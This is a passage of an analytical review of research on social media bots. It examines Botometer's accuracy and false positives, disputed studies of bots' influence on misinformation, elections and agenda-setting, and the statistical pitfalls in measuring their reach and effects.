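There is some evidence that detectors make this second kind of mistake. In a study of the Twitter debate about masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, described by Gallwitz and Kreil, researchers examined 500 randomly chosen users by hand and found no bots. Botometer had labelled 29 of the 500 as bots, and many of these were simply "hyper-active tweeters". Very active users reach more people and may hold stronger views, so flagging them would make bots look more influential and divisive than they are.

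Botometer has also flagged people who hardly tweet. Counting these people as bots would make bots look less influential, because they reach almost nobody. Whether a study overstates or understates the influence of bots therefore depends on which people the detector mistook for bots. This problem affects most studies that link bots to viral stories or political conflict, and a larger sample does not fix it, because the detector makes the same mistakes on the additional accounts.

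### Testing Botometer on known accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested version 3 of Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. They combined five datasets with 4,134 usable accounts in English and German. Two datasets covered politicians, with 516 members of the German parliament in one and 502 members of the US Congress in the other. A third had 928 mostly English-language bots, many from a public directory of creative bots, and a fourth had 27 German-language bots. The fifth, with 699 bots and 1,462 people, came from Botometer's developers, who had used it to train the tool. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser requested a score for every account once a day for three months in 2019.

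One common measure of a detector is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Botometer reached 0.94 in its makers' published test. It reached 0.93 in telling American politicians from bots, but only 0.77 in telling German politicians from the same bots.

This measure does not reflect how rare bots are, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also resampled their data to create populations with 15% bots. They then applied two thresholds from published studies.

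| Accounts | Threshold | Flagged accounts that were bots | Bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five datasets | Bot score of 0.76 | 59% | 20% |
| German politicians and mostly English-language bots | Bot score of 0.76 | 24% | 10% |
| All five datasets | Automation probability of 0.25 | 55% | 29% |
| German politicians and mostly English-language bots | Automation probability of 0.25 | 30% | 18% |

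These figures imply that with all five datasets and a threshold of 0.76, Botometer would flag only about 5% of accounts in a population where 15% were bots. Even with this cautious threshold, four in ten of the flagged accounts would be people. If only 5% of the population were bots and the error rates stayed the same, about seven in ten flagged accounts would be people.

Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the 928 bots crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once, as did 7% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Two teams that scored the same accounts in different weeks could therefore have identified different accounts as bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also advise against comparing groups by their score distributions instead of their bot counts, because groups with the same share of bots can have quite different distributions.

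Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians with scores above 0.76 and found one whose account might qualify, because it automatically copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted during the period.

The test is less informative about missed bots, because most of the 928 bots openly described themselves as bots. A person can easily recognise a labelled poetry bot, but a detector trained largely on spam may have had no similar accounts in its training data. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser plausibly argue that a detector should at least manage such easy cases and that deceptive bots would be harder, but we can't tell from their data how many deceptive bots Botometer would miss.

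Botometer's makers released version 4 in 2020, which combined several classifiers, each specialised in particular kinds of account. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that it performed better and dealt with some of their criticism, but they still considered its training data inadequate for languages other than English. They recommend using Botometer only as one step in a process where people also examine the accounts.

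### Checking the flagged accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that studies based on Botometer had investigated little except false positives. Their evidence included its results for members of Congress who were on Twitter. In April 2018, with a threshold of 0.5, Botometer flagged 47% of them as bots, but in May 2019 it flagged 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's makers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of people. If so, the improvement would be little evidence of its accuracy on other accounts. In May 2019 it still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa.

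Cresci and colleagues, who include two members of the Botometer team, object that politicians' accounts are unrepresentative. Teams of staff often run them with scheduling software, so some may be partly automated. This is a fair objection to using politicians as stand-ins for ordinary users, but a weaker defence of Botometer's results for Congress. Staff habits are unlikely to have changed enough in thirteen months to explain why the share of members labelled as bots fell from 47% to 0.4%.

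Keller and Klinger reported that the share of bots among followers of German parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil tried to repeat the study in May 2019, using the same threshold of 0.76, Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 followers as bots, or 51.8%.

Gallwitz and Kreil then sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, 109 in all. They examined when each account posted, which apps it used and how it interacted with other users, and found no social bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, and they found that any new account with a single tweet got a score close to the maximum. One of these accounts belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never received an answer. Other accounts had been inactive for months or years, or had shared Instagram posts or scores from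 a mobile game.

Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the exercise with a sample of 132 flagged accounts from the vaccine study, because Dunn and colleagues had shared their list of 197,971 supposed bots. Eleven of the accounts no longer existed. Gallwitz and Kreil judged that people, including doctors, public health officials and medical researchers, ran 116 of the other 121 without any automation. The remaining five used some automation, for example to post job openings or links about pit bulls, but none was trying to spread criticism of vaccines.

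Cresci and colleagues reply that the party study was not a replication, because it used a different set of followers and a different version of Botometer, so the jump from 9.9% to 51.8% does not prove that Keller and Klinger's figure was wrong. They are right, and Gallwitz and Kreil should not have concluded that the best estimate for 2017 was zero. But if a new version of Botometer can raise the share of a population labelled as bots from a tenth to half at the same threshold, then a threshold of 0.76 has no fixed meaning, and readers have no particular reason to trust the earlier figure either.

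Cresci and colleagues also object that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only 0.04% of the flagged accounts. The percentage matters much less than how many accounts they inspected and how they chose them. If a tenth of the flagged accounts had been social bots, an even selection of 109 would almost certainly have included several. They found none, which is consistent with a true share of up to about 2.7%, or about 7,300 accounts. The sample therefore shows that Botometer's flags were mostly wrong in this population, but it is too small to rule out thousands of bots. Gallwitz and Kreil also did not examine any followers that Botometer had cleared, some of whom could have been bots.

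Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Cresci and colleagues count partly automated accounts as bots, so they object when Gallwitz and Kreil treat a person whose posts arrive through another app as fully human. Under their definition, a few of the 109 accounts might count as bots, but someone who tweeted once and left would not. They also object to how Gallwitz and Kreil treat accounts that had disappeared. In the vaccine study, Gallwitz and Kreil estimate that about 190,000 people were wrongly flagged, assuming that the 11 missing accounts were like the rest. If all 11 were bots that Twitter had removed, the automated share of the sample would rise from 4% to 12%, but most of the flags would still be wrong.

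Cresci and colleagues make a stronger case when they object to Gallwitz and Kreil's verdict that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed", since Gallwitz and Kreil examined one detector and a handful of studies. In several other cases, platforms removed accounts after researchers had identified them as bots, or independently removed accounts that matched researchers' findings. Gallwitz and Kreil also wrote that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Since then, *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) has described a network of at least 686 LLM-run accounts on X that posed as conservatives and replied to real users' posts about American elections.

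The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", that no detector finds every type of bot, and that researchers should always check some of the results by hand. The Botometer studies that skipped this check gave unreliable bot counts, however good the tool is.

### Why laboratory accuracy is a poor guide

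Developers usually test a new detector on accounts held back from a labelled dataset, often with excellent results. But those accounts came from the same sources as the training data and may share quirks that bots elsewhere lack. Cresci and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hays and colleagues trained very simple classifiers, with as few as four features, on particular datasets. The results suggested that a few features were enough to identify the bots in any one dataset.

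Cresci and colleagues consider it unfair to compare such classifiers with general-purpose detectors, which have to work on many kinds of account. They accept that the datasets are biased but say that this is mostly unavoidable. One operator creates and runs many bots for one purpose, so the bots resemble one another, and researchers can only collect examples from networks already found. By then the accounts are often several years old. A detector can therefore score very well on known networks but miss an undiscovered one.

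According to the guide to bot detection in *Social Bots* (2023), the best solution is to label a batch of accounts in the setting under study as bots or people and train a classifier on them, but this is often not feasible. Labelling also depends on people's ability to recognise bots, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser note that crowdsourced labellers have failed with the more complex accounts.

### Language models and lost data

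Language models make bots harder to label. Simple bots could be spotted because they posted the same text repeatedly, or replies that made no sense. An account run by an LLM can write a different, relevant reply to each post. In March 2025 Cresci and colleagues wrote that such accounts evade current detection models, citing studies from 2023 and 2024.

Text-based detection features are the most at risk from large language models (LLMs). An LLM-run account might still be identified by its creation date, posting rhythm or contacts, but its operator can set it to stop posting at night and to post irregularly. Better detection of machine-written text would not solve the problem, because people also use chatbots to write their posts, and a detector that treated such text as proof of a bot would wrongly flag these people as bots. Cresci and colleagues report that some researchers doubt bot detection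 can remain viable in the long term.

Researchers have lost much of the data they need to keep up with new bots. The bot detector Botometer collected its data through Twitter's API, but Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023. Reddit also restricted free access, and Meta announced the end of CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Without current data, researchers cannot easily collect examples of new bots or run a detector on a large scale. The restrictions hardly affect bot operators, who can control accounts through phones or virtual phones instead of the API.

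The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data on reasonable request. TikTok, Meta and Google have opened programmes to do this. Cresci and colleagues found that, as of March 2025, these programmes were much more limited than the access researchers had before, and that their application procedures were strict and opaque. Mastodon and Bluesky are more open, but they have fewer users, and nobody has a reliable set of labelled bots from either. Much of the evidence about bots therefore still describes Twitter before 2023, when most bots could not hold a conversation.

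### Looking for groups

Many researchers have turned from judging single accounts to looking for groups that behave alike. These methods are usually unsupervised, meaning they need no labelled examples. A program might record which posts each account reposted and when, calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, and link the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Researchers can then examine the clusters of linked accounts more closely.

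If two accounts each repost ten items chosen randomly and independently from 10,000, the expected overlap is 0.01 items, so an overlap of eight would almost never happen by chance. If the program finds 200 accounts that all overlap this much and repost within the same few seconds, a common operator is a likely explanation. This method works even if each account looks human on its own, and using a language model to write better posts doesn't hide the shared reposts or their timing.

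But people do not choose at random, and supporters of a candidate normally follow many of the same accounts and repost many of the same messages. The program therefore needs a realistic estimate of how similar genuine supporters are, and someone still has to set a threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser warn that this threshold can be as arbitrary as one for a bot score. Each method also detects only certain behaviour. Cresci and colleagues note that a detector of synchronised retweeting would probably be useless against bots that only follow accounts to inflate their popularity. Coordination also does not prove that software ran the accounts, since activists or paid trolls can be just as well organised.

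### One in four replies in Georgia

Companies also publish estimates of fake activity, often during elections. In November 2026, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported that as many as one in four replies on X about the race for governor of Georgia came from inauthentic accounts. The estimate came from Cyabra, an Israeli company that analyses online manipulation. A week later, *Inauthentic social media activity sought to sow distrust in midterms, report finds* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported Cyabra's estimate that such accounts had written 18.7% of X posts about five races on Election Day.

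The Georgia figure is a peak share of replies, for periods that included the week of a debate. A few busy accounts can post a large share of replies, and "inauthentic" can include fake profiles that people run by hand, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of the accounts were bots. Cyabra did not determine who operated the accounts or whether they were in the United States.

Cyabra's public summaries of its midterm work do not explain how it classified the accounts. Cyabra's *Inauthentic Activity in the Run-up to Election Day 2026* (2026) gives each finding in a sentence or two, without a threshold, an error rate or a list of accounts. The company's product description, *authenticity analysis*, refers to "proprietary algorithms and behavioral analysis". In Fox Business' *New tool from Cyabra uses AI to crack down on bots*, the company described another of its tools as semi-supervised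 machine learning with about 800 parameters. An outsider could not use any of this to correct the figure for false positives.

A reader also cannot tell whether fake activity in Georgia has grown. Cyabra's *Midterms 2022 Overview* put inauthentic activity at 6–9% in that year's Georgia Senate race and 1–3% in the national discussion. The rise to one in four could reflect more fake accounts, a change in the software, or the difference between measuring all tweets about a race and measuring the replies in its busiest weeks.

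WSB-TV also reported that hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another in the same conversations. That can happen by chance in a busy thread. If a candidate's post attracts 5,000 replies in an hour, more than one arrives every second on average, so almost every reply appears within seconds of another. The pattern becomes suspicious when the same accounts repeatedly do this together, but it is unclear from the summaries whether Cyabra required that.

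In an earlier report, published in August 2025 shortly before Norway's general election, Cyabra said it had found 269 fake profiles attacking the prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, on X. It illustrated the report with 12 anonymised posts, but the images linked to the originals. Journalists at the Norwegian fact-checking organisation Faktisk.no followed the links, and their article *Israeli AI firm claims fake profiles targeted Norwegian PM* reports that at least four of the 12 accounts belonged to real people. One of them, Chris Vonholm, had posted under his own name and picture and confirmed that he had called Støre a "pathetic little man". Cyabra did not answer the journalists' questions about its method.

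Cyabra did not pick its 12 examples at random, so the four wrong ones do not give an error rate for the other 257 profiles. But a company would normally illustrate a report with its clearest cases, so the other classifications may be no more accurate. Eskil Grendahl Sivertsen, an adviser at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, told Faktisk.no that nobody could verify the findings without the criteria Cyabra had used. Nobody can verify the figure of one in four replies in Georgia without the criteria behind it either.

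## Whether bots make messages travel faster and further

In the University of Georgia's *Connecting the bots*, Elena Karahanna, a professor of information systems, makes the usual claim that bots increase how many people a message reaches and how fast it gets to them. Researchers have tested this claim mostly by counting posts. These counts can mislead because they measure how much the bots produce, rather than how many people see a message (its reach) or how many of those people would have missed it without the bots (the bots' causal effect).

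Suppose an operator has 200 bots, and each reposts a news story five times. The volume is 1,000 posts, but if the bots have no followers except one another, their reach is zero. If 5,000 people see one of the reposts, but 4,900 of them would have come across the story anyway, the bots have added only 100 people to its audience. Platform records contain the posts but rarely the views, and nobody can directly observe how many of the viewers would have seen the story without the bots.

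In late August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy in a way that could manipulate the debate. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots and found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement, probably because X had suspended them before they gained any followers. Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts, whereas X's announcement about the bots had 3.2 million views.

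### Bots and low-credibility news

Much of the evidence that bots reach people comes from *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018). The team, which included makers of Botometer, tracked 120 low-credibility sources, websites that fact-checkers or news organisations list as routinely publishing false or misleading stories. These sites published 389,569 articles between mid-May 2016 and the end of March 2017, and the team collected all 13.6 million public tweets that linked to them. They judged websites rather than individual articles, but could verify fewer than 15% of the articles in a random sample. For comparison, they collected 1.1 million tweets linking to articles by fact-checking organisations.

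The team then ran Botometer on a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared at least one link to a low-credibility source. With a threshold of 0.5, it labelled 6% of them as bots, and these accounts had posted 31% of the tweets. On average, they posted about seven times as much as the other accounts. But there were only about 55 of them, so a few unusually busy ones could have changed the 31% considerably. Among the 961 most active sharers, Botometer labelled 33% as bots.

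These figures measure tweet volume. Some accounts posted the same article hundreds or thousands of times, and the more tweets an article had, the more those tweets tended to come from a few accounts. Repeated posts add to the total, but they go mostly to the same followers who could have seen the earlier ones.

The figures also depend on Botometer's labels, which are often wrong. Christian Grimme, a computer scientist in Münster who has criticised the team's methods before, warned in the Science Media Center's *Social Bots verbreiten zu viel Desinformation* that Botometer may have labelled some accounts as bots partly because they shared junk news, since it considers the content of posts. That would create a link between bots and junk news even if software ran none of those accounts. Shao and colleagues found no correlation between bot scores and how much accounts posted, but this does not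 rule out an effect of what they posted.

### The first few seconds

To find out when bots get involved, Shao and colleagues took the 1,000 most viral articles and examined the accounts that shared each one in its first hour. Likely bots were more common in the first few seconds than later. The team conjectured that this early activity exposes many users to an article and so makes it more likely to go viral. *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media*, a review of research relevant to COVID-19, later cited the study but presented this conjecture as a finding, stating that bots retweet articles within seconds, "contributing to the articles going viral".

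The data cannot support that finding, because the team looked only at articles that had gone viral. Suppose a site publishes 10,000 articles and bots share 8,000 of them within seconds. If 1% of articles go viral whether or not bots share them, there will be 80 viral articles with early bots and 20 without. Someone who examined only the viral articles would find that bots had shared 80% of them early, even though the bots made no difference. To detect an effect, researchers would have to include the other 9,900 articles and compare how often articles went viral with and without early bots, which in this example is 1% in both cases.

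Even if stories shared early by bots succeeded more often, that would not show that the bots caused the success, since their operators may choose stories that look likely to do well. Some early automated sharing is also to be expected, because hardly anyone can read an article within seconds of its publication, while some accounts post a site's new articles automatically and will often be the first to share them.

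An account that shares a message early can also look influential simply because more people share it afterwards. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* covers the 2019 British general election, where researchers looked for accounts that had retweeted unusually similar sets of tweets. These coordinated accounts retweeted sooner than others, sat closer to the original tweet in the chain of retweets, and had slightly more users after them in the chain. The last result may follow from the first two. If 100 people share a message one after another, the fifth has 95 people after them and the ninetieth has ten, whether or not either influenced anyone.

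In the same study, links between coordinated accounts and other users levelled off at about half of the links in a chain. Adding coordinated accounts beyond that point drew in no more of the other users. The accounts were not necessarily bots, and earlier work had found little or no correlation between coordination and automation. Still, the operator of a large bot network might well face the same limit.

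### Whether people passed on what bots posted

Retweets by people are better evidence of reach, because someone who retweets a bot has presumably seen its post. Shao and colleagues found that people did most of the retweeting of low-credibility articles, and that they retweeted likely bots almost as much as they retweeted other people. This suggests that they could not tell bots from people or did not care. But if many of the accounts flagged as bots belonged to people, there was often no difference to notice. By contrast, *A new sociology of humans and machines* quotes figures for Twitter in which bots addressing people made up 19% of interactions and people addressing bots made up only 3%.

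The team also found signs that bots targeted people who could spread a story further. Accounts with the highest bot scores tended to mention users with more followers. One account tagged Donald Trump 19 times, always with a link to the same false story, which claimed that illegal immigrants had cast millions of votes. A bot can easily mention a famous user, however, and the study did not measure how often such users shared the stories.

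Like Lou and colleagues, the team found that human tweets about an article rose more than proportionally with bot tweets, and took this as a sign that bots trigger human sharing. But a striking headline attracts both people and bots, and bots that repost whatever is becoming popular could produce the same pattern.

In their most elaborate test, the team simulated removing accounts from a network of 227,363 accounts, connected by retweets of links to low-credibility articles in the months before the 2016 election. They removed accounts one at a time, with all their connections, and recorded how many retweets and different articles were left. They repeated this in several orders, starting with the accounts that others had retweeted most, those that had retweeted others most, or those with the highest bot scores.

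Removing the most retweeted accounts disrupted the network most, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots. Removing the accounts with the highest bot scores was the second-best way to reduce the number of articles, and it also cut retweets effectively once about 10% of accounts were gone. The team concluded that disconnecting a small percentage of likely bots could virtually eliminate the spread of these links. However, 10% of this network is about 22,700 accounts. If 6% of the network's accounts scored above 0.5, as in the random sample, about 9,000 of those removed would have been accounts that Botometer classified as people.

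The test probably exaggerates the effect of removing bots in one way, because it assumes that people who retweeted a bot would otherwise have shared nothing, when the same article may have been available from another account. It understates the effect in another way, because Twitter's records link every retweet to the author of the original tweet, not to the account where the retweeter found it. If a bot retweets a person's message and 50 of the bot's followers then retweet it, all 50 retweets count towards that person's influence and none towards the bot's.

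*An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017) identified bots by hand, simulated the spread of content, and found bots involved in 54.59% of transfers of information between users. This doesn't show that bots made messages travel further, because a message that passed through a bot might have arrived by another route without it.

Four years after the bot study, members of the same laboratory studied the leading spreaders of low-credibility content. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2022) reports that these included pundits with large followings, low-credibility news outlets, people affiliated with those outlets and a range of influencers. This fits the dismantling test, in which the accounts that mattered most were mostly not bots.

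### Why false news outruns true news

Eight months before Shao and colleagues published their study, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral concluded in *The spread of true and false news online* that false news spreads better than true news because of people, not bots. They started with stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated and collected English-language Twitter replies that linked to those fact-checks. They traced each reply back to the tweet it answered and gathered all the retweets of that tweet. They call a chain of retweets with a single origin a cascade. Their data contained about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people.

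True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The top 1% of false cascades commonly reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. These numbers count only people who retweeted the stories, so more people presumably saw them. False stories were also 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the team accounted for differences such as the original account's follower count.

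"The spread of true and false news online" used Botometer to remove likely bots before its main analysis of retweet cascades, then put them back and compared the results. Bots sped up true and false news about equally, and false news spread faster and further than true news with or without them. The result also held with a second bot detector, with a different threshold for classifying accounts as bots, and after removing every cascade that a bot had started. Because fact-checkers may choose unusual stories, three students checked another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The differences between true and false stories were nearly identical in that sample.

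People may prefer false stories because those stories are more novel. The team compared each rumour with tweets users could have seen in the previous 60 days and found that false rumours differed more from those tweets than true ones did. They do not claim that this novelty caused the retweets. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) discusses later work by Juul and Ugander, who concluded that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how "infectious" they are. False content also spread faster in a much smaller dataset from Chile. In *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), it took two hours to involve 3,000 Twitter users, while true content took six, although the average true cascade was slightly larger.

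### How the two studies fit together

Bots can be important to the spread of false news without explaining why it reaches more people than true news. Suppose that without bots a false story would reach 1,000 people and a true one 500, and that bots double these audiences to 2,000 and 1,000. Bots then account for half of the false story's audience but none of its relative advantage, because it reaches twice as many people as the true story with or without them. An equal boost may still be harmful, because the gap between the two audiences grows from 500 people to 1,000.

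The two teams also studied different material. Vosoughi and colleagues compared claims that fact-checkers had found true with claims they had found false. Shao and colleagues compared fact-checks with everything published by a list of disreputable websites, most of it never examined by fact-checkers. Shao's team found no sign that bots amplified fact-checks. But fact-checks are not typical true stories, and bots may ignore them while sharing plenty of ordinary news.

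Researchers disagree about whether removing bots from the data also removes their influence. Shao and colleagues object that Vosoughi and colleagues did not consider bots that reshare links first posted by people. Vosoughi and colleagues did remove bots from cascades that people had started, but they mention removing later human retweets only when a bot had posted the original tweet. If a bot's retweet brought a person's message to 50 other people who passed it on, their retweets may have stayed in the supposedly bot-free data. The comparison would then miss part of the bots' effect, and would miss more of it for false news if bots reshared false stories more often than true ones.

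Detection errors could also explain why bots appeared to affect true and false news equally. If most of the accounts flagged as bots were ordinary people, removing them would be much like removing people at random, which would slow true and false news by similar amounts even if the real bots strongly favoured one. A second detector helps rule this out only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

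*The geography of corporate fake news*, a later study of rumours about companies, found that the accounts that started false stories were slightly more bot-like than those that started true ones, with average Botometer scores of 0.51 and 0.46. These scores describe the accounts that posted the stories and don't show how much further the stories travelled as a result. False stories received about 480 retweets on average and the rest about 20, but the difference in scores is far too small to explain that gap without other evidence.

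### A third of the tweets about an impeachment

Rossetti and Zaman (2023), in *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump*, found an even greater concentration of activity. They collected 67.7 million tweets by 3.6 million accounts between December 2019 and March 2020, and classified 24,150 of the accounts, less than 1%, as bots. These accounts had posted 31% of the tweets, an average of about 870 each, compared with 13 for the other accounts.

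This result follows partly from how Rossetti and Zaman define a "bot", which is an account that retweets at an unusually high rate. Accounts selected for posting a lot will produce a large share of posts, whoever runs them. And 870 tweets over about a hundred days is fewer than nine a day, which a politically engaged person could easily post.

The software scored accounts separately for each day and labelled an account a bot for the whole study if it exceeded the threshold on any day. If the software had a 1% chance each day of misclassifying a person who retweeted often, the chance of labelling that person a bot at least once in 100 days would be 63%. Rossetti and Zaman compared their labels with Botometer's scores for about 7,500 accounts and found good agreement, especially with its score for political "astroturf" bots, but two detectors can agree because both misclassify the same busy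 partisans as bots.

The messages that the bots retweeted most came mainly from famous politicians. More than 8,000 bots retweeted one complaint by Trump about a senator who had voted against him, and Trump received more than twice as many bot retweets as any other account on his side. A president's tweets reach a vast audience without help, so it is hard to say how many people saw these messages only because of bots.

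Rossetti and Zaman tried to measure bots' effect on opinion, not just their volume, using generalized harmonic influence centrality. This measure uses an averaging model of opinion like those described earlier, in which 0 means strongly against Trump and 1 strongly for him. In the model, bots and the people with the most extreme views (the top and bottom tenth) never change their opinions. Everyone else takes the average opinion of the accounts they follow, weighted by how often each account posts. The bots' impact is the difference in these persuadable people's average opinion with and without the bots in the network.

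Suppose a persuadable woman follows two people who each post 13 tweets, one with an opinion of 0 and the other with an opinion of 1. Her opinion settles at 0.5. If she also follows a bot at 1 that posts 870 tweets, her opinion becomes (13 × 0 + 13 × 1 + 870 × 1) / 896, or about 0.99. In the model, she is now an ardent supporter of Trump because one account she follows posts far more than the others. A real person might scroll past the bot's tweets or unfollow it. The measure therefore estimates how bots would change opinions if people responded to them in proportion to their output, and is not based on observed changes in opinion.

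On this measure, anti-Trump bots had more total impact than pro-Trump bots on most days, although there were fewer of them. Individual bots on the two sides had about the same impact. Bots that supported QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory, each had less impact because more of their followers already agreed with them. About one in ten QAnon accounts was a bot by the study's definition.

Rossetti and Zaman also used a program called Detoxify to rate how unpleasant each tweet was, from 0 to 1. In both camps, bots had lower average scores than people, and people who opposed Trump had the highest average. No bot had an average of 0.9 or more, compared with 6% of anti-Trump people and 2% of pro-Trump people. That last comparison is unfair to the people, because someone who tweeted once and swore can easily average 0.9, while an account with hundreds of tweets is unlikely to. The group averages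 do not have this problem, but they reveal little about the bots' own language, because the program rated each retweet on the text of the original message. The scores of accounts that mostly retweet therefore depend on what they repeat.

Within each camp, bots that shared news linked to less trustworthy sites than people did. Rossetti and Zaman concluded that the bots seemed aimed more at spreading information than at agitating users.

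### Whether bots set the political agenda

Even if bots can't easily change people's minds, they might influence which issues get attention. Campaigns, journalists and members of the public compete for this influence, a process that communication researchers call agenda-building. *Social bots as agenda-builders* (Arceneaux, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) examined whether bots take part, using 935,021 tweets from the 2022 elections in Ohio. The tweets came from 32 campaign accounts, 47 newspaper accounts, members of the public and 2,064 accounts that a detector called Tweetbotornot had labelled as bots.

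The team used keyword lists to measure attention to 17 issues and then ran Granger causality tests, which compare two forecasts. The first predicts, for example, how much campaigns will tweet about energy from how much they have tweeted about it before. The second also uses bots' past tweets about energy. If the second forecast is reliably better, bots are said to "Granger-cause" the campaigns' attention.

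On this test, bots led the campaigns on four issues, the newspapers on one and the public on one, while the public led the bots on eight issues. Bots affected the tone of campaign messages more than their subjects, and their effect on negative tone was about twice as large as on positive tone. Bots had almost no effect on the newspapers.

The results for newspapers and the public, one issue each, could easily be due to chance. If the team used the usual 5% standard for each test, without correcting for the number of tests, 17 tests would produce 0.85 false positives on average. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce the four issues found for campaigns, so something probably connected what bots posted with what campaigns posted later.

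Bots' tweets can help to predict a campaign's later tweets without influencing them. If a court rules on abortion at nine in the morning, for example, bots may post about it within minutes, while campaign staff take three hours to agree on a statement. Both are reacting to the ruling, and the staff may not have seen any of the bots' tweets. The same pattern would appear if the bot detector had mistaken quick, angry partisans for bots.

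Arceneaux told Donaldson (2026), in *Study*, that bots had "to a certain extent elbowed the campaigns" into discussing issues more than they might have wanted. In a University of Florida summary, *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment*, the team more cautiously describe the bots' impact as "moderate". Even that may overstate their impact, since the public led the bots on twice as many issues as the bots led the campaigns.

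*Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) applied the same kind of test to much shorter periods. It covers seven topics discussed on Twitter, including climate change. Four of them came in sudden bursts, which the researchers examined in five-minute intervals. In all four, the number of bot tweets helped predict later human activity, and in three, the bots' tone helped predict people's tone about half an hour later. People also retweeted bots much more than bots retweeted people in three of the four, so at least some people had seen the bots' posts. But influence ran in both directions in three of the bursts, and news that reaches fast accounts before slow ones could explain much of the rest.

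### Separating a bot's effect from its choice of posts

To measure a bot's effect on a post, researchers need to know how the post would have done without the bot. The study of CommentRobot, the Weibo bot whose comments drew more human comments and likes to a post, came closer to this than the Twitter studies did. Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov used instrumental variables, a method based on something that affects whether the bot comments but has no other connection with a post's popularity. They also ran a randomised experiment, in which chance rather than the bot determines who gets which treatment.

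These precautions matter because the bot did not choose posts at random. According to INFORMS, bots often gave priority to less active users, although active users gained more from the comments. A simple comparison of posts with and without bot comments could therefore have made the bot look ineffective, since many of the posts it chose would have attracted little attention anyway. If bots instead reposted stories that were already starting to go viral, the same comparison would overstate their effect. The Weibo researchers also found that relevant comments with social cues drew more engagement, so what a bot writes may matter as well as how much it posts.

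## Whether bots feed conflict and divide networks

Bots can spread a message widely without changing how political camps treat each other, so researchers have looked for more direct signs of harm in platform data. Some have studied whether bots add inflammatory material to arguments, and others whether the networks of people around bots become more divided. Most of this research covers crises and campaigns, when people are already angry, which makes it hard to tell how much the bots contributed.

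### Two studies of the Catalan referendum

On 1 October 2017, Catalans voted on independence from Spain in an act of civil disobedience, and police used force against voters. For *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (2018), Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico collected 3.6 million tweets about the vote from 523,000 accounts. The accounts they labelled as bots, nearly one in three, produced 23.6% of the posts and 38.8% of the replies. They concluded that bots were "bombarding Independentists with violent contents" and making the conflict worse.

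The evidence that bots feed conflict is weaker than it sounds. About 19% of all interactions went from bots to people, but 74% of those were retweets and 25% were mentions, which leaves about 1% for replies. A retweet repeats what the person has already written, so it may reach the bot's followers but tells the person nothing new. People who read 2,413 of the tweets for the study also confirmed that bots mainly promoted news headlines from well-connected accounts.

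Software scored the tone of each message. Bots' interactions with people were negative on average among supporters of independence and positive in the other camp. People's interactions with one another followed the same pattern, so the bots matched the tone of each camp. They may have increased the amount of negative material in circulation, but they did not clearly make either camp's conversation more negative. A negative score does not necessarily indicate incitement, because a plain report that police had injured voters would probably get one too.

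To find the camps, Stella and colleagues kept only pairs in which one account had retweeted the other and had also replied to or mentioned it. This left a core of about 12,000 accounts, roughly 2% of the total. They then split the core into two groups with as few links between them as possible. This method always produces two groups, so it can't show that there were only two sides.

The team identified one group as supporters of independence because its hashtags linked freedom and independence with words such as "fight", "shame" and "dictatorship". They write in the main text that the negative associations came only from bots. But in the caption to their map of hashtags, they say this only of terms linked to #sonunesbesties, Catalan for "they are beasts", and say that both people and bots used the rest. If the caption is right, people also used most of the angry vocabulary.

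The people who received the most attention from bots also tended to receive the most from other people. This pattern disappeared when the team shuffled the links at random, so it was not due to chance. But it has a simpler explanation than the claim that bots strategically targeted influential people. Popular people attract more attention from everyone, including software that retweets whatever is popular.

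In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) studied about 630,000 accounts that tweeted about the same referendum and about 880,000 that tweeted in late 2018 about the Yellow Vests, a French protest movement for economic justice. In both cases they labelled about four in ten accounts as unverified bots.

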